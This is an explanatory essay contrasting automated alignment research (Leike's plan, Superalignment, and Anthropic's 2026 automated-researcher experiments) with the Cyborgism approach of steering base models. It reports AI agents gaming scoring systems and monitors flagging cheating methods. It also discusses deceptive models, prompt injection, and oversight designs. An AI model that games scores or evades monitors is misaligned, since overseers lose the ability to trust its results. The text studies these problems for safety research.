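# Cyborgism versus automated alignment research

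## The plan to have AI do alignment research, from Leike's 2022 proposal to Superalignment

AI alignment research studies how to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers have proposed two ways of using AI to speed it up. In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed that AI systems take over a growing share of the research until people mostly review it. In the other approach, which its proposers named Cyborgism in 2023, a person steers a language model and remains the only source of goals.

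Both plans start from the worry that there may not be enough time to solve alignment. Far more people work on making AI systems powerful than on aligning them, and the systems improve quickly. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), nobody knows of an alignment method that would keep working however capable the systems became, and some future problems will be entirely new. Leike complained at the time that alignment researchers had more promising projects than people to pursue them.

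The systems in question are mostly language models. Developers first train such a model on a huge body of text to predict the next piece of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a recipe or a proof, but it isn't yet an assistant that follows instructions. To make it one, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several of the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will rate highly, and then train the language model further to produce answers that score well. OpenAI made its early assistant models, InstructGPT, this way. It reported that people preferred them to a base model 100 times larger, though the extra training used less than 2% of the computation that had gone into the base model GPT-3. Some customers, however,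 found InstructGPT markedly less creative than the base models.

RLHF works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike said the method trains a system to avoid the mistakes that humans would find, whereas developers want it to also avoid the ones humans would miss.

An agent is an AI system that selects actions to reach a goal with little human help. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that base models don't pursue goals of their own "out of the box", so in its view they are not agents. The two plans differ in large part over how far to turn base models into agents for research.

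### Leike's argument

In a March 2022 essay, Leike argued that humans can solve only a tiny part of all the problems there are, and that a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may be beyond them. He proposed a smaller goal, a "minimal viable product" (MVP) for alignment, which would be an AI system aligned well enough to help align more capable ones. Those systems would help align the next generation, and so on up to a full solution, if one exists.

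The MVP would have to be more capable than the AI of 2022, but Leike saw no need for it to be smarter than the best human experts. Machines work faster than people and can try many things in parallel. Nor would every idea have to be good, because Leike found it a lot easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of a million. (This helps only if somebody can pick out the best one. A reviewer who can't gains nothing from the other 999,900.)

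Training a human researcher takes years, but anyone with funds can buy more compute (computing power). If a model can do alignment research, an organisation can turn compute into alignment progress, and the shortage of researchers no longer limits that progress. Leike also thought the MVP would be easier to align than a general-purpose system because it could do its job without access to the open internet. Nor would it have to tell its users everything it had learned, as long as some of what it told them was useful.

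Much of the plan depends on people being able to judge the results. Leike argued that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI assistance, then proposals by humans are stuck too, because their inventors still have to convince others to adopt them. This is a fair reply to anyone who would rather have people do all the research by hand. It shows that both approaches need competent judges, but not that judging is easier than inventing, which critics dispute. Leike also acknowledged that such a system might speed up general AI progress more than alignment.

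### From company plan to Superalignment

By 24 August 2022 the idea had become OpenAI's official approach, in a plan by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They divided the work into training AI systems with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research. The assistance was meant for tasks that people can't evaluate well on their own. In one experiment OpenAI trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who had the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments helped even with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong.

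Under the plan, AI helpers would let human researchers spend less and less of their time producing research and more of it reviewing what AI systems produced. The stated goal was models so well aligned that people could "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor required for alignment research". OpenAI acknowledged that an AI assistant with a subtle bias could pass it on and magnify it. It also acknowledged a more serious risk, that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it wasn't properly aligned. In that case, the company's own systems wouldn't be much help in solving the alignment problem.

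Less than a year later, on 5 July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, announced a more ambitious plan in *Introducing Superalignment*. A new team would work on superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, which they thought could arrive within the decade. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute to align superintelligence step by step. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, and success would require evidence that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

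Leike and Sutskever listed three things the team would have to do to align the first automated researcher:

1. Develop a training method that scales, so that training still gives a useful signal on tasks people find hard to evaluate. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight), and the team would study how a model generalises from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't.
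2. Validate the resulting model, with automated searches for problematic behaviour and for problems in its internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole procedure by training misaligned models on purpose and confirming that the team's methods detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

Leike told Wiblin that validation has to stay separate from training. The team would need to distinguish a system that acts on human intent from one that only appears to while people are watching. If developers train a model on the same tests they use to check it, the model will pass them whether or not it acts on human intent.

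He went into more detail with Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview for the podcast AXRP that same summer. He described a way to measure AI-assisted evaluation on tasks that have no answer key. Researchers take a piece of work, such as computer code, and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show each reviewer one of the two versions at random and record how often reviewers spot the flaw, with and without AI help. They then train a copy of the model to tell the flawed version from the original, and compare its accuracy with how often the model mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. Leike called the difference the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap would mean that the model has information about flaws that its critiques leave out, so the oversight is missing flaws it could have caught.

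Filan wasn't fully satisfied, and asked whether the loop could settle on criticisms that merely sound good to people, with each round of training making the assistants better at producing them. Leike accepted this as a valid concern. In 2023 he could only propose measuring how large the effect was in practice, for instance by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing how much effort it took to get it past the oversight.

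### What the automated researcher would do

Leike pictured AI systems taking over one type of task after another for the whole team, rather than replacing its members one by one, while people concentrated on the remaining tasks. He told Filan that 99% or 99.9% of the tasks would have to be automated to get a lot out of this. If AI does a share *f* of the work and human time is the only limit, output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), which is tenfold at 90%, a hundredfold at 99% and a thousandfold at 99.9%. But reviewing also takes human time. If checking a task took people even 1% as long as doing it, total output could never rise more than a hundredfold, however much they automated.

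Leike sorted the tasks in alignment research into two groups. The first was ordinary machine learning engineering, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. He expected the wider field to automate this first, since anyone who wants more capable AI needs it too. The second was specific to alignment, such as working out which experiments would improve scalable oversight, how to make progress on understanding models' internals, or what to do next after finishing a paper. His team's job would be to automate this second group. He thought experts disagreed so much about the most promising directions that help here would be very valuable.

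An obvious worry is that a system able to do all this would need long-term goals of its own, which would make it dangerous. Leike proposed giving it small, self-contained tasks ("here is our paper, suggest some new experiments") and combining them with a general recipe. Filan saw a tension between this and the 99.9%, because deciding what is worth doing requires a view of the whole problem and is a good part of what makes alignment research hard. Leike replied that people could put the broader aims into the model's instructions and judge each direction it suggested, so that no training run would have to reward the model for how a years-long project turned out. The result might well be a less capable researcher than one trained end to end, but Leike accepted this because the system wouldn't have to compete in a market.

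Filan also raised a more basic objection. An automated alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards goals and understand misalignment very well, and a system with those skills already sounds dangerous. If people can align that system, what is left for it to solve? Leike thought this was an empirical question that depended on the order in which abilities appear. He proposed measuring how good a model was at alarming things, such as keeping up a coherent lie or copying itself out of the company's computers, and comparing that with how much it helped with research. He also thought a good deal would be left to solve, because aligning a superintelligence would require methods very different from those of 2023, perhaps with mathematical guarantees. Rather than start with superintelligence, the first automated researchers would work out how to better align the next version of themselves.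 People would stay in the loop throughout, Leike said, even once they could no longer understand everything the systems were doing.

### The compute pledge and the end of the team

Running large numbers of virtual researchers takes a great deal of compute, and OpenAI had promised that, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured so far would go to aligning superintelligence. Leike told Wiblin that this meant 20% of all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time or had ordered. He called it far more than a threefold increase on earlier alignment spending. He also said that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team.

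The team lasted less than a year. In mid-May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike followed within days. Leike explained publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company.

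Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to 20%. They said it had drawn on the ordinary quarterly budget and that managers had routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. One of them said nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%, which could have meant an even share each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but the same person said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

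OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him and argued for close testing of the models under development, with less weight on theoretical work about future ones. That summer, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was taking none, what the real percentage was. OpenAI answered that it stood by the commitment. Altman wrote on 1 August 2024, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

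The 2023 announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin much the same. But the announcement tied the compute to superintelligence alignment, and "safety efforts" is a much wider category that could include preventing misuse of ChatGPT. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in The New Yorker in 2026 that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. *OpenAI #16*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes the passage, along with a researcher's remark that most of this was on the oldest chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

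All of this is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but it is little evidence about whether Leike's plan could have worked, because nobody tried it at close to the scale he and Sutskever had asked for.

### Where the aim lives on

Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, before the end of May 2024. He announced that his new team would continue the superalignment mission, including automated alignment research.

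OpenAI returned to the idea in a broader form in October 2025, when, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman predicted that by September 2026 OpenAI would have an AI assistant able to do research at an intern's level, with a more capable AI researcher to follow by March 2028. The company declared the first goal met in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. It defines an "intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own. OpenAI still aims to have the automated researcher by March 2028.

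OpenAI has reordered its priorities since 2023. Leike and Sutskever wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, and expected the rest of the field to automate ordinary machine learning without their help. OpenAI now wants an AI researcher for both deep learning and alignment, and presents alignment as something it "can also" do. OpenAI concedes that it can't assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities. Its figures suggest that the kind of work Leike most wanted to automate has been automated least. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning accounts for only a minimal fraction of what the agents write.

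## Cyborgism, in which a person steers a language model

In February 2023, NicholasKees and janus replied to OpenAI's 2022 plan in *Cyborgism*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that many people had objected to the plan but nobody had offered a strong alternative that also took the risks seriously. They proposed leaving the base model as it is and giving people tools and training to think with it. The name came from Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an alignment research company whose staff helped develop the ideas.

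NicholasKees and janus expected that humanity would eventually lose control of its future to one or more powerful autonomous agents, unless people coordinated to prevent it. They wanted to get as much useful work as possible out of AI before then, without making the loss of control come sooner. They opposed OpenAI's plan because of this second condition.

### The case against automated research assistants

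Proponents of cyborgism called a base model a simulator. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A program draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text may contain characters with goals, but on this view the model isn't steering the story towards anything.

That makes a base model a poor substitute for a human researcher, and the authors named four things it lacks:

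- **Goal-directedness.** A small change to the text can send the continuation somewhere quite different, whereas an agent keeps correcting its course towards its goal.
- **Long-term coherence.** The model can take in only a limited stretch of text, and whatever it has already produced counts as evidence about what comes next. One wrong answer therefore makes further wrong answers more likely.
- **Grounding in reality.** Apart from general knowledge, the model has only the prompt to go on. It can't tell what day it is unless the prompt includes the date.
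- **Robustness.** Outputs vary a great deal, and errors compound as the text drifts away from anything in the training data.

An automated research assistant can't be built without fixing all four. A dangerous autonomous agent would need the same fixes, so NicholasKees and janus counted each one as capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. They also expected little benefit. Until the fixes were made, the assistants would be useful only for narrow tasks, and by the time they became really valuable, an agent that threatened humanity would probably be close. OpenAI had acknowledged a similar possibility in its own plan.

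The authors also argued that RLHF, one of the usual fixes, narrows what people can get out of a model and gradually makes it more goal-directed. They noted that ChatGPT plays one limited character that tends to answer in a similar way each time, and that it takes work to get it to reason about unlikely hypotheticals.

Later measurements support their claim that tuning narrows a model's output. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared two versions of the language model Llama-3-8B on open-ended requests. The base version's answers were 3.15 times more diverse, but the version tuned as an assistant scored 5.95 times higher on quality. Tuning causes both differences by concentrating probability on fewer, better continuations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) cites studies in which working with less varied models made people's own results less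 varied.

NicholasKees and janus attribute much of OpenAI's tuning to a fear of bad headlines, which alignment researchers needn't share. One commenter objected that a model has a faulty picture of the world if it writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" when nobody has asked it to play a role, and that researchers have reason to want that fixed too.

The authors put two compromises that fall short of a full agent, the genie and the oracle, in the same class as agents, because building either requires much the same repairs. They took both ideas from the blogger Scott Alexander. A genie needs every skill an agent needs and differs mainly in that it stops after carrying out an order and waits for the next one. An oracle answers a question and then waits. It has to actually try to answer, because correct answers are only a small fraction of the ways a text that opens with a question could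 continue. It also has to break a hard question into parts without getting lost, keep up with current facts and avoid constant mistakes.

By this reasoning, Leike's idea of giving the automated researcher only small, self-contained tasks wouldn't help much, because a researcher that works this way is a genie. The authors' argument is about the research needed to build any of the three, and they left open whether a finished oracle or genie would be safer to use than an agent.

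### Turning the flaws into uses

If a person supplies the goals, nobody has to repair the model. The authors argued that each of the four flaws then becomes useful:

| What the base model lacks | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Take the text in any direction, because the model has no aim of its own that would pull it back |
| Long-term coherence | Clear the context and get a fresh attempt at a problem, which is hard for somebody who has been stuck on it for weeks |
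| Grounding in reality | Have the model reason from false or impossible assumptions, or in the voice of almost any character |
| Robustness | Generate many answers and keep the best, which may be far better than the average |

The last row shows why these researchers could do without RLHF. A company that sells a chatbot has to worry about its worst answers, but a researcher who reads every answer before using it can throw the bad ones away.

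"Cyborgism" defines a cyborg as a person and a language model working together, where both contribute thoughts but only the person's preferences direct the thinking. Its near-term plan was for developers to build more tools that give a person fine control over a base model, and for alignment researchers to practise with them until they had a feel for how the model behaves. Its longer-term vision, which it describes as extremely speculative, included models personalised to their operators and signals from brain activity as part of the prompt.

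They admitted that it's hard to make a tool more useful without making it more of an agent. Their example was a missile. An engineer can improve its shape and the aim of its launcher, but unpredictable wind limits its accuracy until somebody installs a computer that corrects the course in flight, which hands a little of the goal-directed behaviour to the machine. They also foresaw a temptation to record what the human operators do and automate it. This is a serious problem for the plan, because an operator who keeps picking the best of several continuations produces the sort of data that developers use to train a reward model.

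### Loom and janus's testimony

"Cyborgism" gives Loom, a text interface that janus built for GPT-3, as its main example of a cyborg tool. The operator writes an opening, and Loom generates several continuations side by side. The operator picks one, edits it if necessary, and generates another batch from the end of it or from any earlier point. Loom saves every branch in a tree, so the operator can drop a line that has gone wrong and return to an earlier one. One version also shows the probability the model assigned to each word. Loom gives the operator control over the text and shows a sample of what the model might have written, which lets the operator learn how the model responds to different prompts.

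In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus described how Loom came about. In the summer of 2020, the only public access to GPT-3 was through a game called AI Dungeon, which janus used for hours a day. The first continuation was usually much worse than what janus could get after enough retries, but the game couldn't store alternatives. So janus built a web page that ran many copies of the game at once and displayed up to a dozen continuations together. The results improved so much that janus was at times almost convinced the company had switched to a stronger model. After getting direct access to GPT-3, janus built Loom.

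With Loom, janus generated sometimes fewer than 5 continuations at each step and sometimes more than 100, depending on how hard it was to get a satisfactory one. The next branching point was usually no more than a paragraph away. Most of the time, janus wrote very little and steered the model by choosing among its continuations. The largest resulting tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300.

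Janus did some of this for alignment research, using the model to explore new concepts, draft forum posts from outlines, and criticise ideas through simulated conversations with alignment researchers. It became a running joke that when a collaborator suggested something, it had appeared in GPT's output days or months before.

Even so, janus wrote that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because it was still too weak. It helped indirectly, because many hours with the model gave janus a better idea of how such systems work. In 2020, janus reported, this included writing about why it helps to have a model reason step by step, two years before this was widely recognised.

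This is a case report by one very enthusiastic user, with nothing to compare it against. It is good evidence that a person can steer a base model precisely by choosing among its outputs, and reasonable evidence that doing so teaches the person about language models. It contains almost no evidence that Loom speeds up alignment research, and the authors called much of their evidence anecdotal.

### Is the person the only one steering?

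The plan's claim to safety depends on the human being, in the post's words, "the only one steering". In the comments, David Scott Krueger objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of, and he called this the most fundamental objection. Another reader suggested that the person and model together might develop goals that neither had before. A third thought the claim about steering contained an important truth but was false unless qualified, since some of the steering happens in the model's contributions and the characters it simulates sometimes openly pursue goals.

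By a rough calculation, the operator decides very little of what the model writes. Picking one of 5 equally likely continuations supplies log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information, and picking one of 100 supplies about 6.6. A paragraph of 500 letters holds roughly 500 bits, on the common estimate of one bit per letter of English. Janus noticed this too, and wrote that far more seemed to come out than went in.

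The authors answered that something is an agent because its preferences keep nudging its thinking in the same direction, and these nudges add up even though each is weak. On that view, a few bits per paragraph are enough, provided the rest of the text doesn't lean consistently in some other direction. The arithmetic seems right to me, but the conclusion depends entirely on that condition.

A base model trained only to predict text may meet this condition better than a tuned assistant does, but the authors' longer-term ideas include training models on data from the people who operate them. The authors also accepted that nobody had defined agency well enough to say exactly which systems to avoid, and they listed this as a problem to work on.

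### Risks to the operator

A reader called Flipnash had done something similar to what janus did and warned others about it. After long sessions, Flipnash said, the barrier between the operator's own thoughts and the generated text disappeared, so things the characters said could hurt. The model would also continue a negative train of thought for as long as the operator fed it one, and lack of sleep made everything worse.

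Janus recognised the experience and had designed interfaces to bring it about. But janus had found that seeing many continuations at once made any one of them less upsetting, because each was clearly one of countless possible outputs. Janus still thought that only psychologically healthy and resilient people should try it, and that simulators could be addictive for anyone wanting to escape the real world. These are a few people's self-reports, so we can't tell from them how common such harm is, but they suggest that the plan would suit fewer researchers than an ordinary software tool would.

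### The human bottleneck

Other readers objected that a person who has to direct everything will hold everything up. They appealed to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that the tool speeds up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole. Suppose a language model makes 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster. The other 40% takes as long as before, and the 60% shrinks to 6%, so the job takes 46% of the original time and the whole speeds up about 2.2 times. Even if the model did its share instantly, the speed-up could never exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5 times. (The formula for Leike's plan in the previous section is this one with s made infinitely large.)

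One critic would have been very surprised if Cyborgism sped up research by even 50%. For 50% to be the limit, a language model could speed up at most a third of the work, however fast the model was.

Loom illustrates the problem because its operator has to read the continuations. At 250 words a minute, an operator choosing one paragraph would need two minutes to read 5 continuations of 100 words each, and forty minutes to read 100 of them.

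A defender replied that people should stay in the loop for as long as they can, while agreeing that fully autonomous AI would eventually outcompete them. Another reader pointed out that Amdahl's law also limits the damage a misaligned cyborg could do. The authors agreed that speeding up existing kinds of work "will only buy us so much", but they hoped to make new kinds of thinking possible. Amdahl's law doesn't apply to work that nobody could do before. But janus's testimony contains no alignment result from such work, so the bottleneck objection is stronger on the evidence of 2023.

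### What became of the programme

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, an annual survey of the field, still listed cyborgism among the research programmes with public results, in the same group as OpenAI's work on automated alignment research. Posts that link to the original cyborgism post include *Pantheon Interface*, from July 2024.

A year later, Cyborgism no longer had its own entry. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a project of the group Arb Research, lists it only as a cross-reference under research on the characters that language models take on. The review lists janus there and under "model psychopathology", the study of strange behaviour in language models. This fits the testimony that janus had learned more about the models than about how to align them. An April 2026 post that links to *Cyborgism* is a conversation with Anima Labs on the "phenomenology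 of digital minds", which also has little to do with research tools.

This doesn't show that the programme is dead. The reviewers didn't list it as inactive, and they had reorganised their categories that year. They also cover papers and blog posts but not Discord servers, and NicholasKees and janus invited people to organise on a Discord server. Still, any work that continued there left little public trace.

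The post's description of language models still fits base models fairly well, and the 2025 comparison of the two Llama versions suggests that tuning still reduces variety. But the description no longer fits the systems that people use for research. OpenAI's "intern" can carry out tasks that take days, which would be very hard for a system that lost its thread and compounded its own errors as the post described. Developers have largely supplied the abilities that were missing, at least for well-defined work.

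As a result, a researcher who chooses Loom in 2026 gives up days of work by an agent, whereas in 2023 the alternative was an assistant that could do only narrow tasks. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, so in one sense they supply the goals. But the agents choose many of the steps toward those goals, which makes them genies in Cyborgism's terms.

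## What automated alignment researchers achieved in 2026

Anthropic, where Leike had moved in 2024, published two experiments in 2026 with automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose training methods, run experiments and analyse the results themselves. In both, the agents outscored human researchers on problems that Anthropic's researchers call outcome-gradable, meaning that a computer can score every attempt. Other groups found that agents do much worse on open-ended research.

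### Weak-to-strong supervision

The first experiment addressed a problem from the Superalignment team's December 2023 paper, by Burns and colleagues. To study how people could train AI systems smarter than themselves, researchers use a small language model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the smarter system. The small model (the teacher) labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and the large one (the student) trains on those labels. In the worst case, the student ends up no better than the teacher. But the student may have already learned a lot about the task in its earlier training, and then even faulty labels can be enough to get it to use that knowledge.

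Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the training succeeds:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. In a hypothetical example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 4.6 of the 20 percentage points, a PGR of 0.23. At 79.4%, its PGR would be 0.97. Even with a PGR of 1, the student would still get one answer in five wrong.

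### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents built on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, and reported the results in April 2026 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The student was a base model with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the teacher had about half a billion.

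Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents could then build on this work. Each had its own isolated workspace, but they shared a forum for findings and a store for code, and a remote server returned the PGR of anything they submitted. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

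The comparison favored the agents, which could invent new methods and worked far more hours, while the two researchers tuned existing methods. But the agents' hours were cheap compared with human work, 800 hours of which would have cost $120,000 before computing costs, at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers for its later study.

Most of the agents' methods are simple enough to explain. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them (PGR 0.68). Another estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of example, used the student's own guesses to correct the labels, and retrained (0.78). A third kept only the examples whose labels best fitted the way the student already grouped similar texts (0.75), an idea that Wen and colleagues called alien. Wen and colleagues reported that understanding and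 checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's view that judging is easier than inventing, at least when people already know from a score which methods work.

The 0.97 score is probably inflated. The agents could submit unlimited attempts, so they were in effect choosing methods by their score on the test data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledged. Some agents also gamed the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Testing the methods on tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop them is a better check.

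Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the two best methods judged mathematical answers and computer code. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's abilities before training, and this student was much weaker at code.

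A trial on a production model was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's training infrastructure, and the gain was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it was the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78. The trial does not show how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had asked Sonnet 4 for its guesses too crudely, but they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

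This experiment relied mostly on the PGR score to pick the best idea out of many. Anthropic concluded that large numbers of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", a feel for which ideas will work. If so, the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to designing good evaluations. Anthropic also hoped that a weak-to-strong method effective across many fields could one day be used to train agents to judge research that has no automatic score. The results on code and on Sonnet 4 suggest that such a method is still some way off.

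### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved on to misbehaviour that existing models show, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten failures, including deception, deferring to a user's stated beliefs (sycophancy) and complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model.

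After other agents surveyed the literature, each research agent wrote up a method before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

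On each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closes:

share closed = (trained score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of its gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one benchmark. With 90% on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. If any share is zero or negative, the score is zero.

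Having several benchmarks made a large difference. Chen and colleagues also let a team optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap in the main runs, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains largely held up on models up to 4.7 times larger and in audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour in another.

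However, the methods made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues had a check to reject methods that damaged general abilities, but it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours per idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

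The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, though. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, but some of those ideas might have needed only a small repair. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it was probably partly due to luck. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledged both problems and didn't treat the results as a direct comparison.

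In the deception results, the agents' advantage depends heavily on which human proposals they are compared with. Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with 20% for the human proposals. But the 85% is an average over several runs of the best method in each, while the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals, good and bad. Against the best human proposal, Anthropic puts the agents' advantage at only 20%. The best agent method and the best human proposal were also similar, as both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without it.

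For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods. On deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The gains between the middle and the top of the ranking may therefore have raised benchmark scores without improving behaviour much, although four audited methods per failure are too few to be sure.

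Chen and colleagues then tried the approach on a far more capable model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. It made more than 50 attempts, and its best dataset had about 2,400 examples. After training on that dataset, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

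This result is much more encouraging than April's half-point gain on Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 chose its data by the score on this same audit, whereas Anthropic's own training has to deal with far more than ten failures. The two models also score close together on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, at 156 and 158, so the result doesn't show a much weaker model aligning a stronger one.

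After the main runs, another monitor read the agents' records and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. Chen and colleagues reported none of the flagged methods as results.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Without a test for a failure, the agents have no measure to improve. Training runs of 30 minutes allow hundreds of attempts, but failures that appear only over days of work would allow far fewer, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

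### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would any other submission. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind most of the August results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

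The agents began with directions much like those the human authors had taken, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and they never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This raises doubts about Leike's plan, which relies on AI critiques to improve oversight, because the agents had such critiques and couldn't make good use of them.

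Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

A clear score doesn't guarantee success either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, developed by humans, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

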